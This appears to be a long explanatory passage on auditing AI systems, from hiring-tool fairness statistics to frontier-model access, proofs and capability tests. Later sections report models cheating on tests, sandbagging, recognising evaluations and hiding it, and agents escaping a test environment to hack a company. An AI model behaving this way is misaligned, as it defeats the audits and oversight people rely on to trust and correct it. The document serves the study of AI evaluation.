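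### Choices that change the verdict

The same employer can pass or fail depending on decisions that the auditor makes, often for defensible reasons.

The ratio depends on which stage of hiring the audit measures. Suppose interviewers hire 36 of the 180 men and 22 of the 88 women. Over the whole process, 6% of men and 5.5% of women get a job, a ratio of 0.92. Under the EEOC guidelines, agencies look first at this "bottom line" and will not usually pursue a single stage if it shows no adverse impact. But that only governs what the agencies pursue. An audit of the tool should report the tool's own ratio, because the women it screened out do not benefit when interviewers favour other women.

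The pool of applicants also matters. If an employer's advertisements discourage women from applying, equal selection rates for men and women would hide the problem. The guidelines let agencies take such discouragement into account.

*The groups.* Here are the same 1,000 applicants, divided by race as well as sex:

| Number who advanced | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 135 of 450 (30%) | 75 of 300 (25%) | 210 of 750 (28%) |
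| Black applicants | 45 of 150 (30%) | 13 of 100 (13%) | 58 of 250 (23%) |

White women advance at 0.83 of the men's rate and black women at 0.43. An auditor who looked only at race would find a ratio of 0.83 and no breach, and one who looked only at sex would find 0.73 and conclude that the system disadvantages women in general. Raji and colleagues recommend designing tests around combinations such as race and sex, because the harm to people who belong to two groups may be greater than the separate harms added together. Such tests are harder to carry out because every subdivision makes the samples smaller.

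*Historical or synthetic data.* Instead of using the employer's records, the auditor could write 500 résumés and submit each one twice, under a man's name and a woman's. Identical scores within every pair would not contradict the ratio of 0.73, because the tool may ignore names but mark down career breaks, which more of the real women had taken. Matched résumés are better for testing whether the tool reacts to a name, and they work for a tool that has no history. The historical records are better for learning who actually gets interviews, provided the vendor has not changed the tool since.

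*The fairness measure.* The impact ratio ignores whether applicants could do the job. Suppose the auditor has some way of telling who was qualified:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 300 | 150 |
| Of these, advanced | 150 (50%) | 75 (50%) |
| Unqualified applicants | 300 | 250 |
| Of these, advanced | 30 (10%) | 13 (5%) |

The tool gives qualified women and qualified men the same chance of selection, so it passes a test of equal opportunity even though it fails the four-fifths rule. That result is a good defence only if the label "qualified" is accurate. If the label comes from managers' past ratings and those managers underrated women, the test will make a biased tool look fair.

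In the COMPAS dispute, the audit result depended on the measure of fairness used. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes how analysis with the auditing software AVOIR supported ProPublica's charge of bias under one measure and the defence by Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, under another.

An audit involves so many defensible choices that an auditor who tries them all can nearly always find one that suits the client. Auditors can guard against this by writing down their plan before seeing the results and reporting any later change.

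### Judging the result and reporting it

A technical team that gets a bad result will want to know how close to parity is close enough. Raji and colleagues raised this question in 2020 and had no general answer, but they hoped auditors could develop thresholds like those in safety engineering. The four-fifths rule is one such threshold, but breaching it does not settle whether a procedure is discriminatory. Under the EEOC guidelines, a procedure with adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, usually by showing that it predicts or measures something important to the job. The employer should also look for an equally valid procedure with less adverse impact. Evidence that justifies using a test on a pass/fail basis may not justify using it to rank people, as many hiring tools do.

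The rule's official standing is now in doubt. On 9 June 2026 the US Department of Justice issued an opinion that the EEOC's approach to unequal outcomes is unconstitutional, arguing that the guidelines pressured employers into racial discrimination. The National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) explains that the opinion binds federal agencies but is not a court ruling. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind much of the guidelines from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

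Auditors will probably keep calculating impact ratios anyway. The law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that adverse-impact analysis is a statistical method, not a legal theory, and that data can also help prove intentional discrimination. Local rules such as New York City's hiring-audit law also rely on the ratio.

The auditor's report should explain how the auditor reached the verdict, since a bare "pass" or "fail" would leave out most of the findings. For the hiring tool, a fair conclusion might read: "Over six months the tool advanced women at 73% of the rate for men. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. We cannot tell from these data whether the long-run ratio is below 80%, and we did not examine whether the tool predicts job performance." The auditor would also include the version of the tool, the source of the records, the rule for withdrawn applicants and the results by race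 and sex.

### Repeating the test on a system in use

The result describes a past six-month period, but applicants change, recruiters learn to work around the tool, and the vendor updates it. Vadlamani and colleagues therefore want auditors to monitor deployed systems continuously. The auditor would state a constraint, such as an impact ratio of at least 0.8, keep estimating the risk that the system is violating it, and trigger an intervention when that risk gets too high.

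Repeated testing needs different statistics from a single test. If an auditor checks a perfectly fair tool every month, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Some statistical methods keep the overall false alarm rate fixed however often the auditor tests, and Vadlamani and colleagues point to these as a basis for auditing. Even with these methods, an auditor can track selection rates every month but can check the tool's mistakes only among the people hired, because the employer never learns how well the people it rejected would have done the job.

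### Chatbots and agents

An auditor can count how many applicants a hiring tool advances, but a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, and no record shows which answers were good. The auditor therefore has to write the test cases and decide how to grade the replies. The criteria for safety are also vaguer than those for fairness in hiring, which at least has the four-fifths rule. Much safety research assumes, as Vadlamani and colleagues put it, that "we know unsafe behavior when we see it".

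Suppose the employer's chatbot interviews applicants and writes a summary of each one for the recruiter. The auditor could write 200 scripts for fictional applicants, covering different jobs and awkward features such as a gap in employment. The auditor would then run each script under a man's name and a woman's, repeating each version several times to distinguish the effect of the name from the chatbot's ordinary variation between runs.

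Some scripts should try to make the chatbot fail. Raji and colleagues call this adversarial testing, and base it on the list of feared failures drawn up earlier in the audit. One fictional applicant might mention a pregnancy in passing, and another might ask the chatbot to give her top marks. Such cases help auditors find faults but can't be used to estimate how common the faults are, since real applicants seldom behave that way. A sample of real conversations is better for that, though averages can mislead when people use one system for very different things. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of teachers planning lessons and programmers writing software with the same model.

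Graders can answer narrow questions, such as whether a summary mentions family plans or leaves out a qualification that the applicant stated, more consistently than a vague one like "Is this summary fair?" They should not see the applicant's name, and at least two people should grade a sample independently. High overall agreement can be misleading when bad answers are rare. If two graders each mark 10 of 100 summaries as unfair and agree on 90, they have agreed on only 5 of the 15 that either of them marked. When agreement on the marked summaries is this low, the auditor should rewrite the questions before grading the rest.

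Reading thousands of transcripts is slow, so an auditor may use another AI model as the grader. Vadlamani and colleagues ask who then audits the auditor. A partial answer is to have people grade a random sample and measure the model's mistakes. Suppose the sample shows that the AI grader catches 90% of unfair summaries but also flags 5% of fair ones. If it flags 80 of 1,000 summaries in the full test, the estimated true rate is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 3.5%, and about 48 of the 80 flags are false alarms. Without the correction, the auditor would report 8%, more than twice the estimated true rate. The auditor also needs to check the grader's errors separately for men and women, because a grader that is harsher on one sex could create an apparent difference or hide a real one.

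Auditors need to read the individual failures as well as measure performance. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* cites a 2020 account of auditing radiology software, in which a radiologist and a data scientist had to spend hours together going through every case the AI got wrong. A chatbot audit needs similar pairs, perhaps a recruiter and an engineer.

An agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, needs a further kind of test because it acts as well as writes. Suppose an agent arranges the interviews by reading applicants' emails, editing the recruiter's calendar and sending invitations. The auditor would build a copy of the mailbox and calendar with fictional applicants, so that mistakes hurt nobody, and then grade both the final calendar and the log of actions. The agent might book every interview correctly but tell one applicant about another's medical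 appointment, which only the log would show. Vadlamani and colleagues cite a public forum in which people strongly supported requiring agents to get explicit consent before completing tasks that involve sensitive health or financial data. An auditor can check the log for this consent quite easily.

The criterion also has to specify how reliable the agent must be. An agent that handles a task correctly 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of getting it right eight times in a row. That reliability may be acceptable for scheduling, where a recruiter can correct a double booking, but not for sending rejections. A failure that happens once in ten thousand runs could easily not appear in a few hundred test runs.

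## How much access does an auditor need?

The access an auditor needs depends on the question. An auditor can often learn whether a hiring tool favours men from its outputs alone, but may have to alter a frontier model to find out whether it has a dangerous skill that it normally refuses to use. Outside auditors seldom get that kind of access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) reviewed outside audits of the leading models in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, and all the audits they knew of had relied on black-box access, with at most a few supporting documents. Access has since improved, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, still call it inconsistent and say that evaluators usually get days rather than weeks.

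### Black-box access

With black-box access, an auditor can send a system any input and see the output. For the hiring tool, the auditor might submit matched résumés under men's and women's names. For a frontier model, the auditor might ask for help with a cyberattack in hundreds of wordings and count how often the model complies.

The auditor cannot establish that a failure never happens, because there are too many possible inputs to test. Suppose an engineer has planted a backdoor in the hiring tool, so that any résumé containing a certain phrase gets top marks. Unless the auditor uses that phrase, the tests will not reveal the backdoor. Casper and colleagues report that black-box methods are unreliable for finding backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Black-box methods are also poor at finding the causes of failures. An auditor can ask a language model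 why it rejected an applicant, but such explanations tend not to match the model's actual reasoning.

Refusals are hard to interpret too. If a frontier model won't help with a cyberattack, it may lack the skill, its training may have taught it to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the request. The difference matters because someone who stole the model would run it without the filter. The developer can help evaluators identify the cause without giving them access to the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues suggest switching off the filters, supplying a version without safety training, or letting evaluators read the model's written reasoning.

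### Partial access to the internals

Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability that a model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose the employer's chatbot answers "yes" or "no" when a recruiter asks whether to interview someone. For the same résumé, it says yes 30% of the time under a man's name and 28% under a woman's. An auditor who could only count answers would need about 8,000 runs under each name for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, while one who could see the probabilities would need one run under each name. One run isn't enough if the chatbot reasons in writing before it answers, since the reasoning varies between runs and changes the probabilities.

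An auditor still cannot tell from the probabilities why the name matters. Sharing them also reveals more than the developer may want, because researchers have used them to work out details of a model's size and architecture.

### White-box access

With white-box access, an auditor can inspect the model's parameters and internal computations. One benefit is that the auditor can search for failures more efficiently, by calculating how small changes to an input would affect the output and following the changes that bring the model closer to failing. The resulting attacks are often strings of gibberish that no human tester would think of. Outsiders without white-box access can get part of this benefit by developing attacks on open models and then trying them on the model they are auditing. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and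 Claude 2 this way.

White-box access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Black-box tests can only accumulate examples in which it doesn't. With white-box access, the auditor can train a classifier to distinguish conservative users from liberal ones using the model's internal activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the difference and so can't act on it. Success is less informative, because a model may represent a user's politics without using that information. Casper and colleagues admit that these methods are imperfect.

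White-box access helps much more in some cases than in others. In one experiment, a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective that a team with only black-box access missed. In another study, white-box lie detectors were only slightly better than black-box ones. Even complete access to a model doesn't show an auditor how a company uses it.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. Auditors use it to find out what a model could do if someone removed its safeguards. A model trained to refuse questions about making pathogens often still has the knowledge to answer them, and researchers have undone safety training with a small number of harmful examples. An auditor can do the same and test the model again. If it still cannot answer, that is much better evidence that it lacks the knowledge than a refusal would be.

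This matters most when a developer publishes the model's weights or lets customers fine-tune it. But an auditor can't learn from fine-tuning how often the released version will misbehave in ordinary use, and fine-tuning adds little to an audit of a hiring tool's selection rates.

### Documents, training data and staff

To answer questions about the company's conduct, such as whether it knew of a flaw and ignored it, an auditor needs internal test results, design documents and conversations with staff. Casper and colleagues call this "outside-the-box" access. It also speeds up other tests, since an auditor who can use the developer's own fine-tuning code may avoid weeks of work.

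Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, in *Auditing AI*, examine what an auditor could learn from four kinds of information:

- Training data shows how carefully a company collected and cleaned its examples. It does not settle whether a hiring tool discriminates, because the same data can produce a tool that does and one that doesn't.
- The training procedure includes the goal that developers set for the system, so it can expose a badly chosen goal. It is also the most likely of the four to give away trade secrets.
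- The untrained model is the system's structure before it has learned anything. Twitter published something like this for its recommendation algorithm. Readers learned that half the posts came from accounts that the user did not follow, but they couldn't work out how the system would behave.
- The trained model is the only one of the four from which an auditor can determine the system's behaviour.

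Cen and colleagues conclude that black-box access to the trained model is often "more than enough", and compare it to crash-testing a car without inspecting every component. They are mostly interested in measurable outcomes, such as a tool's effect on different races, while Casper and colleagues, whom they seem to contradict, are mostly concerned with rare failures and hidden abilities. The crash-test comparison suits measurable outcomes better, because a car can crash in far fewer ways than a person can write a prompt. Cen and colleagues also accept that someone contesting a decision may need to know how the system reached it.

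### Trading access for data and computing power

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied each probe's size, the number of queries it got and how far into the audited model its access reached, and ran each combination 64 times. Where two combinations perform equally well, an auditor can trade one resource for another.

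In the first task, the probes estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers to audit and allowed between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. For the larger probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. More access to the model's internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs.

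The second task was to catch a developer who cheats by returning the model's answer to a different input. The score is the chance that a probe rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes given only the model's yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.5, however many queries they had. On average, access to the raw number behind the prediction added 0.08, and access to the internal layers added another 0.11. An auditor who suspects this kind of cheating therefore can't make up for poor access with more queries.

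In the third task, the probes looked for lies told by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Guessing again scores 0.5:

| | 100 example replies | 3,000 example replies |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to one internal layer raised the probes' average score slightly more than having thirty times as many examples did, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. But the probes had learned from models instructed to deceive. On other kinds of lie, the average score of the probes with the most data and access fell from 0.99 to 0.67. More data often made this worse, and so did more access for some kinds of lie, perhaps because the probes had learned the peculiarities of their training examples.

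Goyal and colleagues conclude that regulators should specify access, data and computing power together for each type of audit. This is sensible, but regulators cannot yet use the paper's figures to decide how much of each to require. The classifiers in the first two tasks took only five inputs, far fewer than a real hiring tool uses, and in the third task the value of access differed considerably between the four language models.

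Auditors also need enough time. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, yet two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The code also calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update, but that a model with a large jump in abilities may require white-box access.

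### Why developers object

Developers have some good reasons to limit access. Competitors can use even ordinary queries to copy a model's abilities, and researchers have used them to extract training text. An auditor who learns how to get past a model's safeguards has information that criminals would want. Training data and applicants' files contain personal details. Supervising auditors takes staff time and may delay a release.

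Casper and colleagues answer that other industries handle similar risks. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, and financial auditors sign confidentiality agreements. An AI developer could likewise have auditors work on site, on computers it controls. It could also let them run white-box tests remotely, through an interface that doesn't give them the parameters. Or auditors could write their tests using a mock model and mock data, and the developer could run those tests on the real model and data. Designing a safe and flexible interface is still a research problem, because some seemingly harmless outputs would let an auditor reconstruct the parameters.

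These measures won't remove every risk, but developers already take a similar risk with their own employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire. Developers also have a less respectable reason to refuse, because an auditor might find something embarrassing or legally damaging. One way to test whether a developer's concern about its secrets is sincere is to offer an arrangement that protects them and see whether it accepts.

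Auditors can work on site and still have little access. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation was METR's, which three researchers conducted over six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

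The main AI companies have since promised outside evaluators more access, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes, but the terms are disputed. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what evaluators publish, citing trade secrets. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking companies to give evaluators full editorial control and let them disclose what access they had. Evaluators have to negotiate for these conditions unless a statute sets the terms, as Illinois's does.

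### Proving a result without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company convince an auditor that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. For example, a vendor could use one to prove that its secret ranking model produced certain scores for an auditor's test applicants.

1. The vendor gives the auditor a commitment, a short code computed from the model. The code doesn't reveal the model, but the vendor can't switch to another model without the code changing.
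2. The vendor runs the model on the applicants and writes out every step as additions and multiplications.
3. The vendor encodes this record as a polynomial, a formula like 3x² + 2x + 1 but with perhaps millions of terms.
4. The auditor picks a few values of x at random, and the vendor shows that the polynomial gives the right results there. Random masking keeps these results from revealing anything else.

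The last step works because two different polynomials rarely agree. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and two different polynomials whose highest power is a million agree at no more than a million points. If the auditor chooses from more than 10^70 points, a vendor that has faked even one step will almost certainly fail the check.

Checking a proof is usually quick, but producing one can be slow. These times come from different machines:

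| What the company proves | Model's parameters | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One credit-risk score | 7,800 | 0.7 seconds | 0.15 seconds |
| A model's performance on one text the auditor chose | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds | Under 0.5 seconds |
| One step of fine-tuning | 13 billion | 327 seconds | 47 seconds |
| One pass through a prompt of about 1,500 words | 13 billion | 803 seconds | Seconds at most |

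The credit-risk figures come from *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025). Generating the proof took about 100,000 times as long as running the model, but the model was so fast that a vendor could prove 1,000 scores in about 12 minutes. The second row comes from *zkLLMPoT* (2026), and the last two come from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). At the speed in the last row, proving the results of 1,000 long prompts would take more than nine days on a single chip.

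*Beyond Training* (2026) concluded in September that proofs of this kind required too much computation to be ready for frontier models. That may change soon. Xia and colleagues list a system from the vendor Attestable that proves 53 tokens (word fragments) a second for a 31-billion-parameter model. Audits are also a relatively easy use, since the developer has to prove only a sample of results rather than every reply to customers. Secure hardware is an alternative that requires less computation. In published tests, running a model inside a protected part of a chip took roughly 1 to 2 times as long as normal, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

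A valid proof covers only the model that the company committed to, and the company could run a different one for its customers. Scaramuzza and colleagues say that ruling this out takes a separate check on the live service. The proof also covers a version of the model with rounded numbers, which may differ slightly from the original. Xia and colleagues add that a provider could choose a large model's parameters so that it works like a much smaller one, and the proof would still be valid.

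The biggest limitation for an auditor is that the proof establishes only the claim that someone specified. A vendor can prove that its tool's impact ratio on 1,000 test applicants was 0.85, but not that those applicants resemble the real ones, or that 0.85 is fair. An auditor looking for unknown faults still needs to explore the model.

### Auditing without permission

Journalists and academics often audit systems without the owner's agreement. The developer doesn't control what they ask or publish, but they usually have only black-box access, and the company can close their accounts or may sue them for breaking its terms of service. In the United States, researchers have also feared prosecution under the federal computer-misuse law. Several, including Christian Sandvig, challenged the law in court because they wanted to use fake profiles to test hiring websites for discrimination. In *Sandvig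 v. Barr* (2020), a federal court held that breaking a public website's terms of service in this way was not a crime under that law. The ruling didn't stop companies from suing for breach of contract or banning researchers.

A safe harbour would protect researchers who follow certain rules, such as reporting a dangerous flaw to the company before publishing it. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to promise not to sue good-faith safety researchers or suspend their accounts. Developers could do this without revealing any secrets, so the trade-secret objection has little force. The harder problem is distinguishing researchers who are testing a model's safeguards from criminals posing as researchers. A company that decides this alone could exclude its critics, which is a good reason to have an independent body review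 disputed cases.

A safe harbour protects researchers but does not give them any data. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give data to researchers vetted by a national regulator, for research on risks to society such as the spread of illegal content. Hartmann, Pereira and colleagues (2024) point out in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* that the EU's AI Act gives researchers no comparable right. A vetted researcher might therefore get data on how a very large platform recommends jobs, but would have no such right to data from an employer that uses a hiring tool to rank applicants. Hartmann and colleagues want the EU to extend access to AI systems, at least high-risk ones, and to let journalists and campaign groups use it too.

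## What can an audit prove, and what can it not?

An audit is much better at proving that something has gone wrong than at proving that nothing will. A single case is enough to establish a failure. If an auditor gets a frontier model to write working malicious software, the developer can no longer claim that the model always refuses, and anyone with the same version can repeat the test. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning and found many cases of cheating on the tests. It could conclude from these cases that GPT-5 sometimes cheats without knowing how often.

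Auditors can also show that a measured disparity is unlikely to be due to chance, as in the hiring example, where women advanced at 73% of the men's rate. They can check whether a company followed a required process, too. If a developer's own rules call for a test of hacking skill before each release, the auditor can compare the dates of the test and the release. A missing test is strong evidence that the developer broke its rules. Staff may have run a test badly or ignored the result, so a completed test is weaker evidence that the developer took care.

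Regulators and customers usually want to know something broader, such as whether the model is safe. The answer depends on inputs nobody has tried and uses that haven't happened yet.

### Rare failures

Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 tests on a chatbot and it passes them all. The chatbot may still fail occasionally. If it fails in a fraction p of uses, the chance of 3,000 passes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The auditor looks for the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

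(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / 3000 ≈ 3 / 3000 = 0.1%

If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would have been less than 5% likely. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n tests without a failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For a chatbot with ten million uses a day, even a low rate allows many failures:

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day the bound allows |
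|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the auditor wrote 300 scenarios and reworded each one ten times, the 3,000 tests may provide little more evidence than 300 would, and the bound could be close to 1%. The rule also assumes that the auditor notices every failure.

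Auditors can learn more from the same number of tests by concentrating on the uses where a failure would matter. For example, an auditor worried about dangerous medical advice could run all 3,000 tests on medical questions. If the auditor finds no failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1% of medical conversations. If one conversation in a thousand is about medicine, that is one in a million of all conversations, or ten a day. This only works if the auditor knows where the failures would occur. Deliberately searching for failures also helps, especially with access to the model's internals.

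None of these bounds is much use against criminals, because they don't choose prompts at random. They keep trying until one works, and can then reuse it thousands of times. For misuse, the auditor would do better to report how much skilled effort it took to get past the safeguards.

### Tests that measure something else

A test can be precise and still not measure the property the law names. Casper and colleagues point out that a system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination but have biases in its underlying reasoning. For frontier models, the gap between the test and the legal concept can be much wider.

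Suppose a legislature requires extra safeguards for any model that can do a full day of expert work unsupervised. An auditor would probably turn to the best-known measure of this kind, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each agent's results:

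chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the agent's "50% time horizon".

Whether 50% is the right reliability level depends on the law's purpose. If b is 1, an agent with a ten-hour horizon would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about six minutes. That shorter horizon would matter to someone deciding whether to leave the agent in charge of a power station, but someone worried about hackers would care about the ten hours or more, because a hacker can run the agent again after it fails. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one accurately.

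METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, since it designs them to be self-contained and easy to score automatically. It says that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The extrapolation may account for part of this gap, but the gap is too large for an auditor to treat the two kinds of figure as interchangeable.

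Even on METR's own tasks, time horizons are hard to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

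The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the estimated speed of progress barely changed under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could move an individual horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If an auditor measured a horizon of six hours, the real one might be between 2.6 and 13.8 hours. Measurements this uncertain would be good enough for tracking a trend, but not for deciding whether a model has crossed an eight-hour limit.

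A legislature could avoid the argument by writing a specific test into the law, but companies would then have a reason to train their models to pass it. An auditor can instead use several tests, compare the results with performance on real work, and report the scores separately from any inference about what the model could do.

### Tests that understate a model's ability

An audit can prove that a model has an ability by showing it succeed at a task, but a failed task doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. The auditor may have tested it badly, for example by writing an unclear prompt, leaving out a tool it needed, or setting too small a computing budget. AI researchers call the work of getting a model to perform at its best "elicitation", and weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is.

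The chance of seeing a model succeed also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task one time in ten. An auditor who tries it six times, as METR does for each of its tasks, has a 47% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.9⁶). A criminal who tries it 50 times has a 99.5% chance.

METR tries to reduce the problem by first running the model on a small set of development tasks. Its staff use these to choose the software that gives the model its tools and to fix failures that have nothing to do with ability. They then run the main tests and check afterwards whether the model had enough computing budget. They also look for runs in which the model cheated, since those would overstate its ability. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks. Auditors can also plot the model's score against the effort they put in. If the score was still rising when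 the budget ran out, they haven't found the limit of its ability.

A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. METR judged this unlikely for GPT-5, based partly on the review of the model's reasoning. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" of questions, and its answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. Such a checklist takes little effort, but it depends on the company's honesty.

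Tests can also become too easy. If a model solves nearly everything, the auditor learns only that its ability is above a certain level. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Harder tasks are expensive to create because someone has to do them first. In an earlier version of the task set, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

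METR has since added harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and conclude that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks require judgment and have no answer that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them, finding none useful. That result is informative about today's models, but it took experts time to reach, and experts can disagree about whether a design is useful in a way that they can't about whether a program runs.

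### Findings that expire

An audit describes a particular version of a system with particular tools and users, any of which can change the next day. A model that can only write text might draft a fraudulent email, but the same model connected to an email account could send it to thousands of people. Users can also change a system's behaviour. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and withdrew within a day after users got it to post racist messages.

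Repairs also make an audit out of date. Vadlamani and colleagues note that a company fixing a deployed model has to work quickly and usually can't retrain it from scratch. A hurried fix may cause new faults, so the auditor needs to repeat other tests as well as the one that failed.

An auditor can give each conclusion an expiry date and list the events that would make it expire sooner, such as a new model version, a new tool or a new group of users. The company can rerun a fixed set of tests after smaller changes and call the auditor back if the results change by more than their normal variation.

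Annual audits, which are common in accounting, would be too slow for some questions about frontier developers. According to Kinniment and colleagues, time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow about tenfold in a year, so a year-old audit of a developer's best model may describe a much weaker model than the one its staff now use.

An audit's finding that a system failed in the past still holds after the system changes. If a hiring tool disadvantaged women between January and June, that remains true after the vendor fixes it.

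### Models that recognise tests

Language models can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use, perhaps because the scenario is too neat or the names are obviously invented. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the auditor learns how it behaves in tests but may learn little about how it behaves in ordinary use, and more tests of the same kind would not help.

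The size of the error depends on which tests the model recognises. If it recognised a random 30% of them and behaved perfectly on those, the auditor would still measure a failure rate 70% as high as the true one. But the most dramatic scenarios, such as an invitation to sabotage a laboratory, are probably the easiest to recognise, and they matter most for catastrophic risk.

Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment that the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported in August 2026. The researchers gave frontier models the same tasks but changed who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the person appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. According to Jacob Steinhardt,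 who leads Transluce, such recognition is no longer visible in newer models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

An auditor may be able to tell from a model's internal activations that it has recognised a test, even if the model doesn't write this down. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model as a pair. The first turns activations, which are long lists of numbers, into a description in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the numbers. When Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases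 in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so.

The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's tools for reading a model's internal activity are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The tools are becoming more necessary, though, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has likewise reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

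Auditors can also study real use, where there is no test for the model to recognise. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model when it doesn't detect that anyone is looking. Steinhardt objected that this does not help anyone anticipate new problems. Samples of real use are good for measuring common behaviour, but an auditor can't wait for someone to attempt a biological attack to see how the model responds. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also warns that researchers poorly understand the limits of many monitoring techniques.

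### Companies that prepare a cleaner system

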